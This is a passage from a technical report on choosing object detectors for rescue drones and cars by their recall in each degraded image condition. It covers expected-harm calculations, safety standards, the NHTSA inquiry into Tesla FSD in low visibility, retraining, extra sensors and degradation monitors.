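where *v* is the speed of the drone, *t* the exposure time and *g* the width of ground that one pixel covers. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second and each pixel covers 2 centimetres. In daylight, with an exposure of 1/500 of a second, the blur is one pixel long. A blur of 100 pixels, the strongest on HERIDAL, would need an exposure of a fifth of a second. Gusts of wind that rotate the camera can add a good deal more.

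By this estimate, such a blur is unrealistic for steady flight in daylight but more plausible at dusk, when the camera needs longer exposures. The picture would then also be dark, and the benchmark never combines blur with darkness.

### Which results need a field test?

The synthetic result that best predicts real failures is that detectors trained on daylight images do poorly in the dark. The same weakness appears on BDD100K and ACDC, and on VisDrone, though the missing control leaves some doubt there. Finding nobody in simulated low light is reason enough to keep a detector out of night searches until it works in a test on real night images. The simulation doesn't predict the exact recall, which depends on the camera, the street lighting and how far the simulation darkens the picture.

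A good score on synthetic corruptions is weaker evidence about real conditions than a bad score. YOLOv11 found 86% of the people in the SARD dataset under the strongest simulated rain, but the simulation didn't include water on the lens or people taking shelter, so a team that intends to fly in rain should test the detector in real rain.

A choice between two detectors that depends on which does better in a single condition always needs a field test. Synthetic snow has the best record at predicting which model does better, though only for segmentation models, and synthetic fog has a poor record. None of these tests on real images covers smoke, dust, muddy water or firelit haze, so the evidence for Faster R-CNN's lead over YOLOv11 in firelit haze comes entirely from simulation.

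Such a test should run all the candidate detectors on the same real images, and on clear images of the same places taken with the same camera at the same height. It should leave automatic exposure on if the system will use it. It should also record the strength of the condition, for example as visibility in metres or as a light reading, because the detectors may rank differently in thin fog and thick fog.

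## How should a vision component be chosen for a safety-relevant use?

A buyer should first exclude every detector that misses too many people in any condition the system will meet, and then choose the remaining detector with the lowest expected harm. Only this last step should use an average, weighted according to the planned use. On the SARD drone images, this procedure selects different detectors for different missions, and for some missions it excludes them all.

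### The procedure

1. State the operational design domain, the circumstances in which the system has to work.
2. List the conditions in that domain and estimate how many people the system will encounter in each.
3. Set a minimum recall for each condition, based on the harm that a miss causes there.
4. Exclude every candidate that falls short in any condition.
5. Rank the remaining candidates by expected harm.

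For a search drone, the domain includes the camera, the flying height, the hours of the day and the weather. A team may write "day and night, in any weather", but then every candidate has to pass in all of those conditions.

Exposure, the estimate in step 2, should count missing people, not flying hours. If half of a team's missing people got lost in storms, storms have an exposure of one half, even if the team spends 80% of its hours in clear weather. Leaving a condition such as dusk off the list gives it an exposure of zero, as if the team never flew at dusk.

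The minimum recall can come from the search plan. Suppose a team flies over every place three times and accepts that one person in eight stays unfound. If the passes were independent, a detector with recall *r* would miss a person on all three with probability (1 − *r*)³, so *r* has to be at least 0.5. For *n* passes and a tolerated share *q*, the minimum is

$$r_{\min}=1-q^{1/n}$$

In practice, the results of passes over the same spot are correlated, so this is the lowest defensible value. The method the detector replaces gives another minimum. If a crew member watching the video finds 60% of the people in smoke, a detector that finds 50% makes the search worse once the crew stops watching.

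For a car, the minimum also needs to specify a distance. A car that starts braking half a second after detection and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 69 metres from 100 km/h. High recall for pedestrians 30 metres away would therefore be good evidence that a detector is suitable for city streets, but nearly worthless as evidence that it is suitable for motorways.

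A candidate should pass only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its recall is above the minimum. This puts the burden of proof on the candidate, as a non-inferiority test does on the new detector. If the minimum is 0.5, a detector with a true recall of 0.55 needs to be tested on about 780 independent people in a condition to have an 80% chance of passing.

### Expected harm

For a detector *d*, let *e* with index *c* be the number of people it will encounter in condition *c*, *R* its recall there, and *k* the cost of missing one person there. The expected harm is

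$$H_d=\sum_{c} e_c\,(1-R_{d,c})\,k_c$$

This is the sum, over all conditions, of exposure times miss rate times the harm of a miss. The harm can be a relative weight. For example, a miss in a burning valley, where fire will reach the person within the hour, might count as three misses in light rain, where a second flight the next morning will usually find the person.

False alarms also cause harm, by using up the operator's time. They need a separate term, which multiplies the number of frames by the false alarms per frame and the time taken to check each one. At Faster R-CNN's false alarm rate in strong glare on SARD, a search of 5,000 frames would produce about 3,800 false alarms, and an operator who spent ten seconds on each would need more than ten hours to check them.

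### A worked choice

The next table applies the procedure to a rescue service that works mostly in floods and storms and sometimes at the edge of a wildfire. The exposures are invented and describe 1,000 encounters, each of which is one person in view during one pass. Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured the recalls on SARD, and the minimum is 0.5 in every condition.

| Condition | Exposure (invented) | Faster R-CNN recall | RT-DETR recall | YOLOv11 recall | Faster R-CNN misses | YOLOv11 misses |
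|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 | 48.4 | 43.6 |
| Strong rain | 200 | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 44.4 | 29.0 |
| Medium muddy water | 150 | 0.538 | 0.476 | 0.575 | 69.3 | 63.8 |
| Medium motion blur | 100 | 0.567 | 0.489 | 0.613 | 43.3 | 38.7 |
| Mild firelit haze | 150 | 0.799 | 0.724 | 0.688 | 30.2 | 46.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 235.6 | 221.9 |

RT-DETR is ruled out because it falls short in muddy water and in motion blur. The upper ends of its intervals there are 0.509 and 0.520, so its true recall may be above 0.5, but the test hasn't shown that it is. The other two detectors pass in every condition, although the lower end of Faster R-CNN's interval in muddy water is only 0.506.

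The buyer is in effect choosing a detector together with a threshold, so RT-DETR might pass with a different one. Its mAP50 is 0.699 in this muddy water and 0.628 in this blur, so at some lower threshold it must find well over half of the people. The supplier could offer it again at such a threshold, provided that the supplier fixes the threshold before the new test and the buyer counts the extra false alarms.

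If every miss is equally harmful, YOLOv11 has the lower expected harm, with 222 misses against 236 for Faster R-CNN. If a miss in firelit haze is three times as harmful as any other, the weighted totals become 315 for YOLOv11 and 296 for Faster R-CNN, so Faster R-CNN has the lower expected harm. The order reverses at a ratio of about 1.8, so the service only needs to decide whether a miss in firelit haze is nearly twice as harmful as any other, not exactly how harmful it is.

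The gap of 14 misses at equal cost may also be due to chance. The published intervals imply that its standard error could be as large as 25 misses in 1,000, depending on how often both detectors miss the same people. The buyer can check this with a paired bootstrap that recomputes both detectors' expected harm on each resample of the images.

### Why not the best average or the best worst case?

Two simpler rules are to choose the detector with the highest average recall and to choose the one with the highest recall in its worst condition. The table below compares these rules with expected harm for three invented missions, all at the highest severity on SARD and with equal costs. It leaves out the minimum for now.

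| Mission | Best average over all nine corruptions | Best worst case within the mission | Least expected harm | Faster R-CNN recall | YOLOv11 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half firelit haze, half smoke | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 0.355 | 0.245 |
| Half rain, half motion blur | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | YOLOv11 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 1% firelit haze, 99% smoke | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | 0.304 | 0.388 |

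A buyer who picks the detector with the best average will choose Faster R-CNN for every mission, because the average is the same whatever conditions the mission involves. With that choice, the team that flies in rain and wind would miss about eight more people in every 100 encounters than with the better detector for those conditions. A buyer who averaged mAP50 instead would choose YOLOv11 for all three missions, including the one near fires, where Faster R-CNN is the better choice.

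The worst-case rule does better if the buyer applies it only to the conditions of the mission. Across all nine corruptions, the detectors tie because each scores zero in the strongest low light. The rule's weakness appears in the third mission, where using it means missing eight more people in every 100 encounters to protect against a haze that the team almost never meets. In the worked choice above, the rule also selects YOLOv11 whatever the costs are, because it depends only on recall in muddy water, where both detectors have their lowest recall.

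Choosing a detector by expected harm alone has the opposite weakness, because it can favor one that performs very poorly in a rare condition. In the third mission, it leads to a detector that finds only one person in ten in firelit haze. A person lost in that haze is no less likely to be missed because the haze is rare, so the minimum recall is needed to rule out such a detector.

A buyer who treats the minimum as exact will also sometimes reject a good detector over a difference with no practical meaning. At the highest severity, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11 both meet a minimum of 0.5 only in glare and rain, so neither qualifies for any of the three missions, yet YOLOv11 falls short in standing water by just 0.005. But changing the minimum after seeing the results would defeat its purpose. A buyer who finds 0.5 too strict should go back to the search plan and show which assumption was wrong.

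Excluding every candidate is useful because it shows the team where the domain is too wide. At medium severity, Faster R-CNN still finds 60.4% of the people in firelit haze and 62.5% in smoke, so it would qualify for a fire mission limited to that density. YOLOv11 would not qualify because it finds 31.0% of the people in medium firelit haze.

### When the exposures are uncertain

Few rescue services know how many people they will look for in smoke next year. They often don't need to know it precisely. The difference in expected harm between two detectors is

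$$H_A-H_B=\sum_{c} e_c\,k_c\,(R_{B,c}-R_{A,c})$$

If *B* has the higher recall in every condition of the mission, it is the better choice whatever the exposures are. YOLOv11 has the higher recall in both rain and motion blur, so a team that expects only those two conditions does not need to estimate the exposures.

When each detector is better in a different condition, the buyer can calculate the share of people in one condition at which the better choice changes. Faster R-CNN leads by 0.308 in strong firelit haze and YOLOv11 leads by 0.088 in strong smoke, so the two have equal expected harm when the share of people in firelit haze is 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.308), or 22%. A fire service that is sure its share is above a quarter can choose Faster R-CNN without estimating the share more precisely.

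Suppose instead that the service knows only that the share lies between 10% and 50%. If it buys Faster R-CNN and the share is 10%, it misses 4.8 more people per 100 encounters than it would have with YOLOv11. If it buys YOLOv11 and the share is 50%, it misses 11 more per 100 than it would have with Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN is the more cautious purchase under the minimax regret rule, because its largest possible number of extra misses is smaller. The result depends on the range, so widening it to include unlikely values can change the answer.

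The result also depends on the test images. On HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11 are nearly tied in the mission that is half firelit haze and half smoke (0.275 and 0.276), and the choice changes at a share of about 50% instead of 22%. Both detectors find almost nobody on HERIDAL in strong rain and motion blur, which the benchmark scales to the size of the image, not of the people in it. Especially for these two effects, a team needs recalls measured at its own image size and on people of a similar size in pixels.

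How often a detector encounters each image condition can also change after purchase. A drone that proves useful at noon may soon be flown at dusk too. A service that logs the conditions of every flight can spot such a change and repeat the calculation.

### From a detector's recall to the safety of a system

A detector with a recall of 0.6 on single images misses four pedestrians in ten, but a car that uses it won't necessarily hit them. The car's camera takes many pictures of each pedestrian, other sensors may detect what the camera misses, and a driver may brake. Each of these can make the system safer than the detector alone, but how much it helps depends on the image conditions.

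Tracking software combines detections over time. To suppress false alarms, a tracker might accept an object only if the detector finds it in at least three of five consecutive frames. If the frames were independent, a recall of 0.9 per frame in good conditions would become 0.99 per object, while a recall of 0.3 in bad conditions would become 0.16, so the tracker would widen the gap between them. But consecutive frames are far from independent. The detector may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat in all five, so even in good conditions the true recall per object can be well below 0.99. Buyers should therefore ask for recall per person over a whole approach, measured on video, as well as recall per image.

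An additional sensor helps most if it fails in different conditions from the first, and averages can't show whether it does. For example, a camera might miss 10% of pedestrians by day and 90% at night, which averages to 50% if half of all encounters happen at night. The next table combines this camera with three hypothetical second sensors that also miss 50% on average. It assumes that the two sensors' misses are independent within each condition.

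| Second sensor | Misses by day | Misses at night | Average | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of camera | 10% | 90% | 50% | 41% |
| Sensor unaffected by light | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Sensor that works best at night | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 25% in all three cases, but the true figure for a second camera of the same type is 41%, because both cameras fail on the same nights. The results for each condition therefore matter even more when choosing a sensor than when choosing a detector.

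A human supervisor can compensate for a detector's degraded performance only after noticing it. A driver whose car is steering smoothly has little warning that the detector is failing, and neither does a drone operator looking at an empty frame. The assessment should therefore cover whether the system detects its own degradation and how many seconds of warning it gives.

### What standards and laws require by condition

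The main standards for road vehicles require developers to deal with difficult conditions, but none sets a minimum recall for fog or darkness.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger these hazards, test the known ones and look for unknown ones. They set their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, adds guidance for machine-learning components, including on whether the training and test data cover the conditions of use.

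UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products that operate without a human driver. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument has to cover the operational design domain and what happens when the vehicle leaves it. The standard sets no pass marks for performance. All three documents fit the procedure above and leave step 3 to the developer, so a buyer can reasonably ask to see the numbers the developer chose.

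Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also name known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Neither article requires a separate accuracy figure for each circumstance, so a provider could arguably comply by reporting one average and noting that darkness may lower it.

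As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so the dates in the 2024 text may no longer hold. Cars and many drones fall under separate EU vehicle and aviation laws, and the Act exempts them from Article 15, but regulators are supposed to take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

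The US rule on automatic emergency braking comes closest to setting a legal minimum for each condition. The version issued in 2024 requires most new cars and light trucks to comply from September 2029. In track tests, a car must brake without touching a pedestrian dummy in daylight, and in darkness of at most 0.2 lux with low beams and with high beams. A car that passes by day but fails at night fails the rule, because results are not averaged across conditions. The rule tests the whole system, not the detector alone. But the tests take place in dry, clear weather and avoid driving into a low sun, so the rule sets no minimum for fog, rain or glare. The test with a child running out from behind parked cars takes place only in daylight.

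### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

Those gaps matter in an open US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether the software detects when poor visibility has degraded its cameras and whether it warns the driver in time.

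NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which according to Electrek (2026) is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. It covers the estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with the software.

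The fatal crash happened in Arizona in November 2023. IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that a 71-year-old woman had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare, and a Model Y with FSD switched on hit her at high speed. Tesla and her family settled their lawsuit in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

In its summary of the preliminary evaluation (2026), also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

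In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. One of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), amounts to a report by condition. It asks for the maximum distance at which the system detects an object, the maximum distance at which it classifies one, and the accuracy of its speed measurements, each separately for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in strength, Tesla has to state the visibility or the density of the fog. Other requests ask:

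- which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how many seconds pass between recognition, alert and disengagement
- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the data for the warning software contained, and how many correct and false warnings it gave
- whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility also led to more missed detections
- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime

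The letter also quotes public statements relevant to the operational design domain, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that has no reason to take over when fog appears, regardless of the instructions in the car.

The requested data will still leave any estimate of risk incomplete, because NHTSA asks for mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility. Nine crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars drove in fog, dust and glare, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. The agency's definition of reduced visibility also excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can overcome, so the case does not test how FSD performs at night.

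The Tesla case is relevant to choosing a vision component because the regulator could not judge the system from its overall performance and had to ask for its performance in each condition. The documents do not show that Tesla relied on an averaged score to choose its cameras or approve its software. The alleged defect, a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver, could occur however the component was chosen.

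Tesla has published only limited answers. It found in its own analysis that an update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, but apparently not the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said a "direct photon-counting" method had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if it has, fog and dust are a separate problem, because they stop light from the object from reaching the camera at all. IT之家 reports that Tesla has also updated its camera hardware and improved its software. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Bloomberg News when the agency upgraded the case in March, according to TTNews.

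Much of the evidence may stay confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers marked parts of its first response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later response that has no public version.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved eight of them to 23 September, including those about the individual crashes and about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The request for detection distances in fog, smoke and glare kept its August deadline. On 5 December 2026, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) treated the investigation as still open and mentioned no recall. The article is labelled as AI-generated from public information, so it is weak evidence for the status of the case.

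## What can be done when every candidate fails in one condition?

The buyer can have a detector retrained for that condition, add a different kind of sensor, or recognise the condition during use and restrict what the system does. In the most severe low light on SARD, where all three drone detectors found no one, retraining raised recall only to between 0.06 and 0.19. Infrared cameras work in the dark but fail in other conditions. Restricting use is the most dependable remedy, but searchers then need another way to find people in the dark.

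### Retraining on the failing condition

Vinaykumar and Kamasani continued training their three SARD detectors on every clean training image plus one copy of each, darkened at random to either the mildest or the middle level of low light. The strongest level never appeared in training, so results at that level show whether the training carries over to deeper darkness. They then chose a new threshold for each detector on clean images and repeated the whole test.

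| After retraining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in the strongest low light (0 before) | 0.121 | 0.059 | 0.188 |
| 95% interval | 0.101 to 0.140 | 0.046 to 0.073 | 0.168 to 0.211 |
| mAP50 in the strongest low light | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.368 |
| Mean change in recall, 24 other corrupted conditions | +0.037 | −0.043 | −0.019 |
| Largest loss in one of the 24 | 0.025 | 0.116 | 0.066 |
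| Conditions with a loss above 0.03 | 0 | 17 | 8 |

The total failure was therefore partly due to a gap in the training data. But even YOLOv11 now finds only about 206 of the 1,097 people. Its mAP50 suggests it could find at least 37% of them at a lower threshold, with more false alarms.

The side effects differ between detectors. RT-DETR lost recall in most of the other conditions and also lost 0.030 on clean images. YOLOv11's mean loss is about as large as the differences between its training runs on clean images, so it may be partly due to chance. Faster R-CNN improved elsewhere, but its threshold also dropped from 0.96 to 0.65. Counting its false alarms would help show how much of the gain came from the lower threshold.

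Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on the mission. Suppose that a share *e* of the missing people are in the strongest low light, that the rest are spread evenly over the 24 other conditions, and that every miss is equally harmful. Retraining YOLOv11 is then worthwhile if 0.188*e* is greater than 0.019(1 − *e*), which means *e* must be above 9%. For RT-DETR, *e* must be above 42%. A team could avoid most of this trade-off by carrying both versions and loading the retrained one only at dusk, but it would still face the side effects when smoke and darkness occurred together.

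The gain in simulated darkness did not carry over to real night images. On the 300 VisDrone pictures, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people, compared with 2 before. Even if those 4 include the original 2, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.5, so there is no evidence of improvement. A retrained detector therefore needs to be tested again in every condition, on real images.

Retraining on damaged data has also had limited success with LiDAR detectors. Han and colleagues retrained two detectors on equal numbers of clean and damaged laser scans, using the same six corruptions at the same severity as in the test, which should have made the test easy. Damage had cut PointRCNN's AP for cars on the KITTI driving dataset from 80.7 to 61.0, and retraining raised it only to 64.7. The AP of the other detector, SECOND, rose from 62.2 to 67.8 on damaged scans but fell by 3.6 points on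 clean ones.

The full method also shrinks the detectors and orders the training scans by difficulty. In one particularly poor trade-off, it lowered SECOND's pedestrian score by 6.1 points on clean scans and raised it by 0.8 on damaged ones.

The gains also depended on distance. With the full method, PointRCNN's AP for cars in damaged scans from the ONCE dataset rose by 15.0 points within 30 metres, by 6.6 points between 30 and 50 metres, and by 0.02 points beyond 50 metres. Han and colleagues suggest that training can't make up for laser returns missing from the scan. A car on a motorway needs to detect objects more than 50 metres away, and this retraining would help it least at that range.

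### Adding another sensor

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects emit and needs no light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend thermal cameras for night searches but did not test any, and neither of their datasets contains thermal images.

Medeiros and colleagues tested infrared detectors on LLVIP, a set of surveillance images of pedestrians. They applied 14 of the usual corruptions at the highest severity to three kinds of detector. The next table shows part of their results for Faster R-CNN. The fine-tuned version started from training on ordinary COCO photographs and then trained on infrared images. The other two blend its weights with those of the COCO version:

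$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{COCO}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{infrared}}$$

A λ of 0.5 gives both versions equal influence, and a λ of 0.2 gives the COCO version most of it.

| Corruption of the infrared image | Fine-tuned (AP50) | Blend, λ = 0.5 (AP50) | Blend, λ = 0.2 (AP50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 96.1 | 93.9 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.0 | 10.6 | 50.6 |
| Zoom blur | 11.2 | 22.8 | 28.0 |
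| Snow | 13.5 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Brightness | 35.4 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| Fog | 50.9 | 84.5 | 89.8 |
| Motion blur | 78.3 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| Pixelation | 87.7 | 85.1 | 66.3 |
| Mean of all 14 | 56.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

A team that replaced its ordinary camera with the fine-tuned infrared detector would exchange a total failure in darkness for one in low contrast. Blending raises the average by 19 points and requires no extra training or computing time in use. But the two blends have almost the same average and differ by 40 points in low contrast, so a team that bought infrared equipment based on its average score would again overlook how detection varies between conditions.

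Low contrast is a realistic problem for thermal cameras, because a person stands out less when the ground is about as warm as skin. However, the software that reduced the contrast was designed for ordinary photographs, so we can't use the zero in the table to predict what happens on a hot evening. The result also depends on the dataset and the severity. On FLIR, a set of infrared images taken from a car, Medeiros and colleagues used severity 2, and reduced contrast lowered the fine-tuned detector's AP50 by only 2 points, while simulated snow cut it from 77.6 to 7.9.

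Cars can combine a camera with LiDAR, which supplies its own light and so also works at night. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 detectors under 27 corruptions. Detectors that used both sensors were generally more robust than camera-only detectors, which were extremely vulnerable to image damage. But among the detectors that used both, there was a trade-off between resistance to damaged images and resistance to damaged laser scans. Training on more varied data helped only a little.

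The combined detectors in the 2025 benchmark *MSC-Bench* keep between 55% and 67% of their clean score on average. The effects of the individual faults are uneven:

- Losing camera images has little effect, even at the highest severity, where five camera views are missing.
- Switching to a laser scanner with fewer beams causes a large loss by itself.
- Incomplete laser echoes do little harm alone but a lot when camera images are missing too.
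- Fog does little harm at a visibility of 300 or 150 metres, but scores fall sharply at 50 metres.

These detectors apparently get most of their information from the laser, so the camera is a weak backup. Dense fog is harder to handle than a broken camera because it affects both sensors at once. A buyer should therefore test these detectors in conditions that degrade both sensors' data, as well as with each sensor switched off.

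Radar also works in darkness, and fog weakens its signal much less than it weakens light. But radar usually gives a coarser picture than a camera or LiDAR, and a pedestrian reflects a weaker signal than a car. Neither benchmark includes radar, so their results don't measure how much it would help.

### Recognising the condition during use

If every sensor fails in the same condition, the system at least needs to detect that condition. For darkness, Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring ambient light from the drone, which is cheap.

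The difficult part is choosing the light level at which to give a warning. The benchmark's mildest setting, an exposure loss of 1.6 stops, leaves a third of the light, and all three detectors already have a recall below 0.5 there on SARD. The benchmark has no setting between that level and full daylight, so a team that requires a recall of 0.5 doesn't know how much earlier the warning should come. Its settings also describe how dark the image is, whereas a light meter measures the light in the surroundings. A camera that lengthens its exposure at dusk can keep the image bright for a while, but with more blur. The team has to find the right light level in test flights with its own camera.

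A light meter also can't recognise smoke, blur or a dirty lens. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* describes a more general monitor that learns to recognise damaged images from the detector's own internal features. It works as follows:

1. A small added network takes features from several layers of the detector and condenses them into a vector *z* of length 1.
2. In training, software damages two different clean images with the same sequence of effects, such as blur followed by noise. The network learns to give these two images similar vectors, and to give images with other damage different ones.
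3. Some of the training images are also cropped and enlarged, which lowers their resolution. The network has to keep these apart from the originals, so it learns to notice small losses of detail.
4. The average vector of many clean images becomes the reference, μ.
5. In use, the monitor measures how far a new image is from this reference:

$$S=1-z\cdot\mu$$

The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The system gives a warning when *S* exceeds a limit. The developer sets this limit on clean images to allow a chosen rate of false alarms. Training needs no examples of missed objects and leaves the detector unchanged. Per image, the monitor adds 0.67 milliseconds to the 4.87 milliseconds that the detector YOLOv10-m takes.

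The next table gives the share of damaged COCO images that the monitor misses when it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The second row shows a simpler monitor that warns when the detector's most confident boxes have low scores.

| Damaged images missed | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor | 26% | 20% | 21% | 12% | 9% |
| Confidence of the detector RetinaNet | 90% | 86% | 79% | 67% | 53% |

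The learned monitor is much better, but a 5% false alarm rate is high for video. At ten images per second, it would mean a false warning every two seconds on average. Combining the scores of many consecutive images should reduce false alarms, but the researchers did not test the monitor on video.

The table also averages over many kinds of damage. The researchers report each kind separately, as the probability that a damaged image scores higher than a clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For noise, fog and most kinds of blur from the usual corruption set, it is about 99% at every severity. For artificial darkening, it stays between 49% and 51% at the first four severities and reaches 98% only at the fifth.

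The monitor may do better in real darkness, because a night image is usually noisy as well as dark, and the monitor recognises noise very well. Mild darkening may also do the detector little harm. Across 120 combinations of damage and severity, the kinds of damage that the monitor recognised most easily tended to lower the detector's mAP the most, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The researchers also tested the monitor on two sets of drone images, VisDrone and UAVDT, where it recognised a mixture of simulated damage about as well as on COCO. But they reported no separate result for darkness on those images, so a light meter is the safer choice for now.

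Real weather is harder to recognise than simulated damage. On driving images that the researchers selected for heavy rain, heavy snow or dense fog, the probability ranged from 64% to 91%. Adding simulated weather to the monitor's training raised the range to 72% to 97%. For light snow, which the monitor could hardly distinguish from clear weather without this addition, the probability rose from 51% to 81%.

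Even a perfect monitor of this kind would detect only damaged images. Clean images from other datasets get similar vectors, which prevents false alarms in new places. But a detector trained on actors in open country could therefore miss most people in a sunny city without any warning. A new camera may also require a new limit.

### Restricting use

Once the system recognises a condition in which the detector fails, it can switch the detector off, slow down or hand over to a person. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that a detector not be the main search method in conditions where it has almost no recall, and that operators know which conditions those are.

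This knowledge changes where a team searches next. Suppose a coordinator thinks there is a probability *p* that a missing person is in a certain valley. If a drone flies over it once and finds no one, and the detector has a recall of *r*, the probability falls to

$$p'=\frac{p\,(1-r)}{1-p\,r}$$

If *p* is 50% and YOLOv11 has its clean recall of 0.891, the probability falls to about 10%, and the coordinator would reasonably send the ground team elsewhere. But in the most severe low light *r* is zero, so the probability stays at 50%. The search software should therefore mark the valley as not yet searched and show the operator that the detector isn't working.

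This protection depends on recognising the condition. If the learned monitor worked as well on a drone as on COCO, the software would still count about one in 11 severely damaged images as searched. It would also send the drone back to about one in 20 of the places it had already photographed clearly.

A car can't simply switch its detector off while driving, but it can slow down until it is able to stop within the distance at which it still detects people reliably. For a detection distance *x*, a delay *t* before braking and a deceleration *a*, the highest safe speed is

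$$v=-at+\sqrt{(at)^2+2ax}$$

With half a second of delay and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car that detects pedestrians at 30 metres can drive at up to 62 km/h and still stop in time. If fog cuts the detection distance to 10 metres, the car has to slow to 32 km/h. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the limit at 30 metres is 49 km/h. Calculating these limits requires the detector's recall at each distance in each condition, and slowing down doesn't help if the detector misses people at any distance.

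Handing over to a person works only if that person can see more than the detector and has enough time to react. A driver in dense fog may have neither, and a warning immediately before a crash, as in some of the Tesla cases, comes too late. A drone operator has more time but may be looking at the same dark image as the detector.

Switching the detector off also means losing whatever it can still find. In the mildest low light on SARD, Faster R-CNN finds 42% of the people, which is too few to rule out an area but better than no search at all. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that in a wide-area search the alternative is often no coverage. A team in that position can keep the detector running and follow up every person it finds, as long as the team doesn't treat images without detections as evidence that nobody is there.
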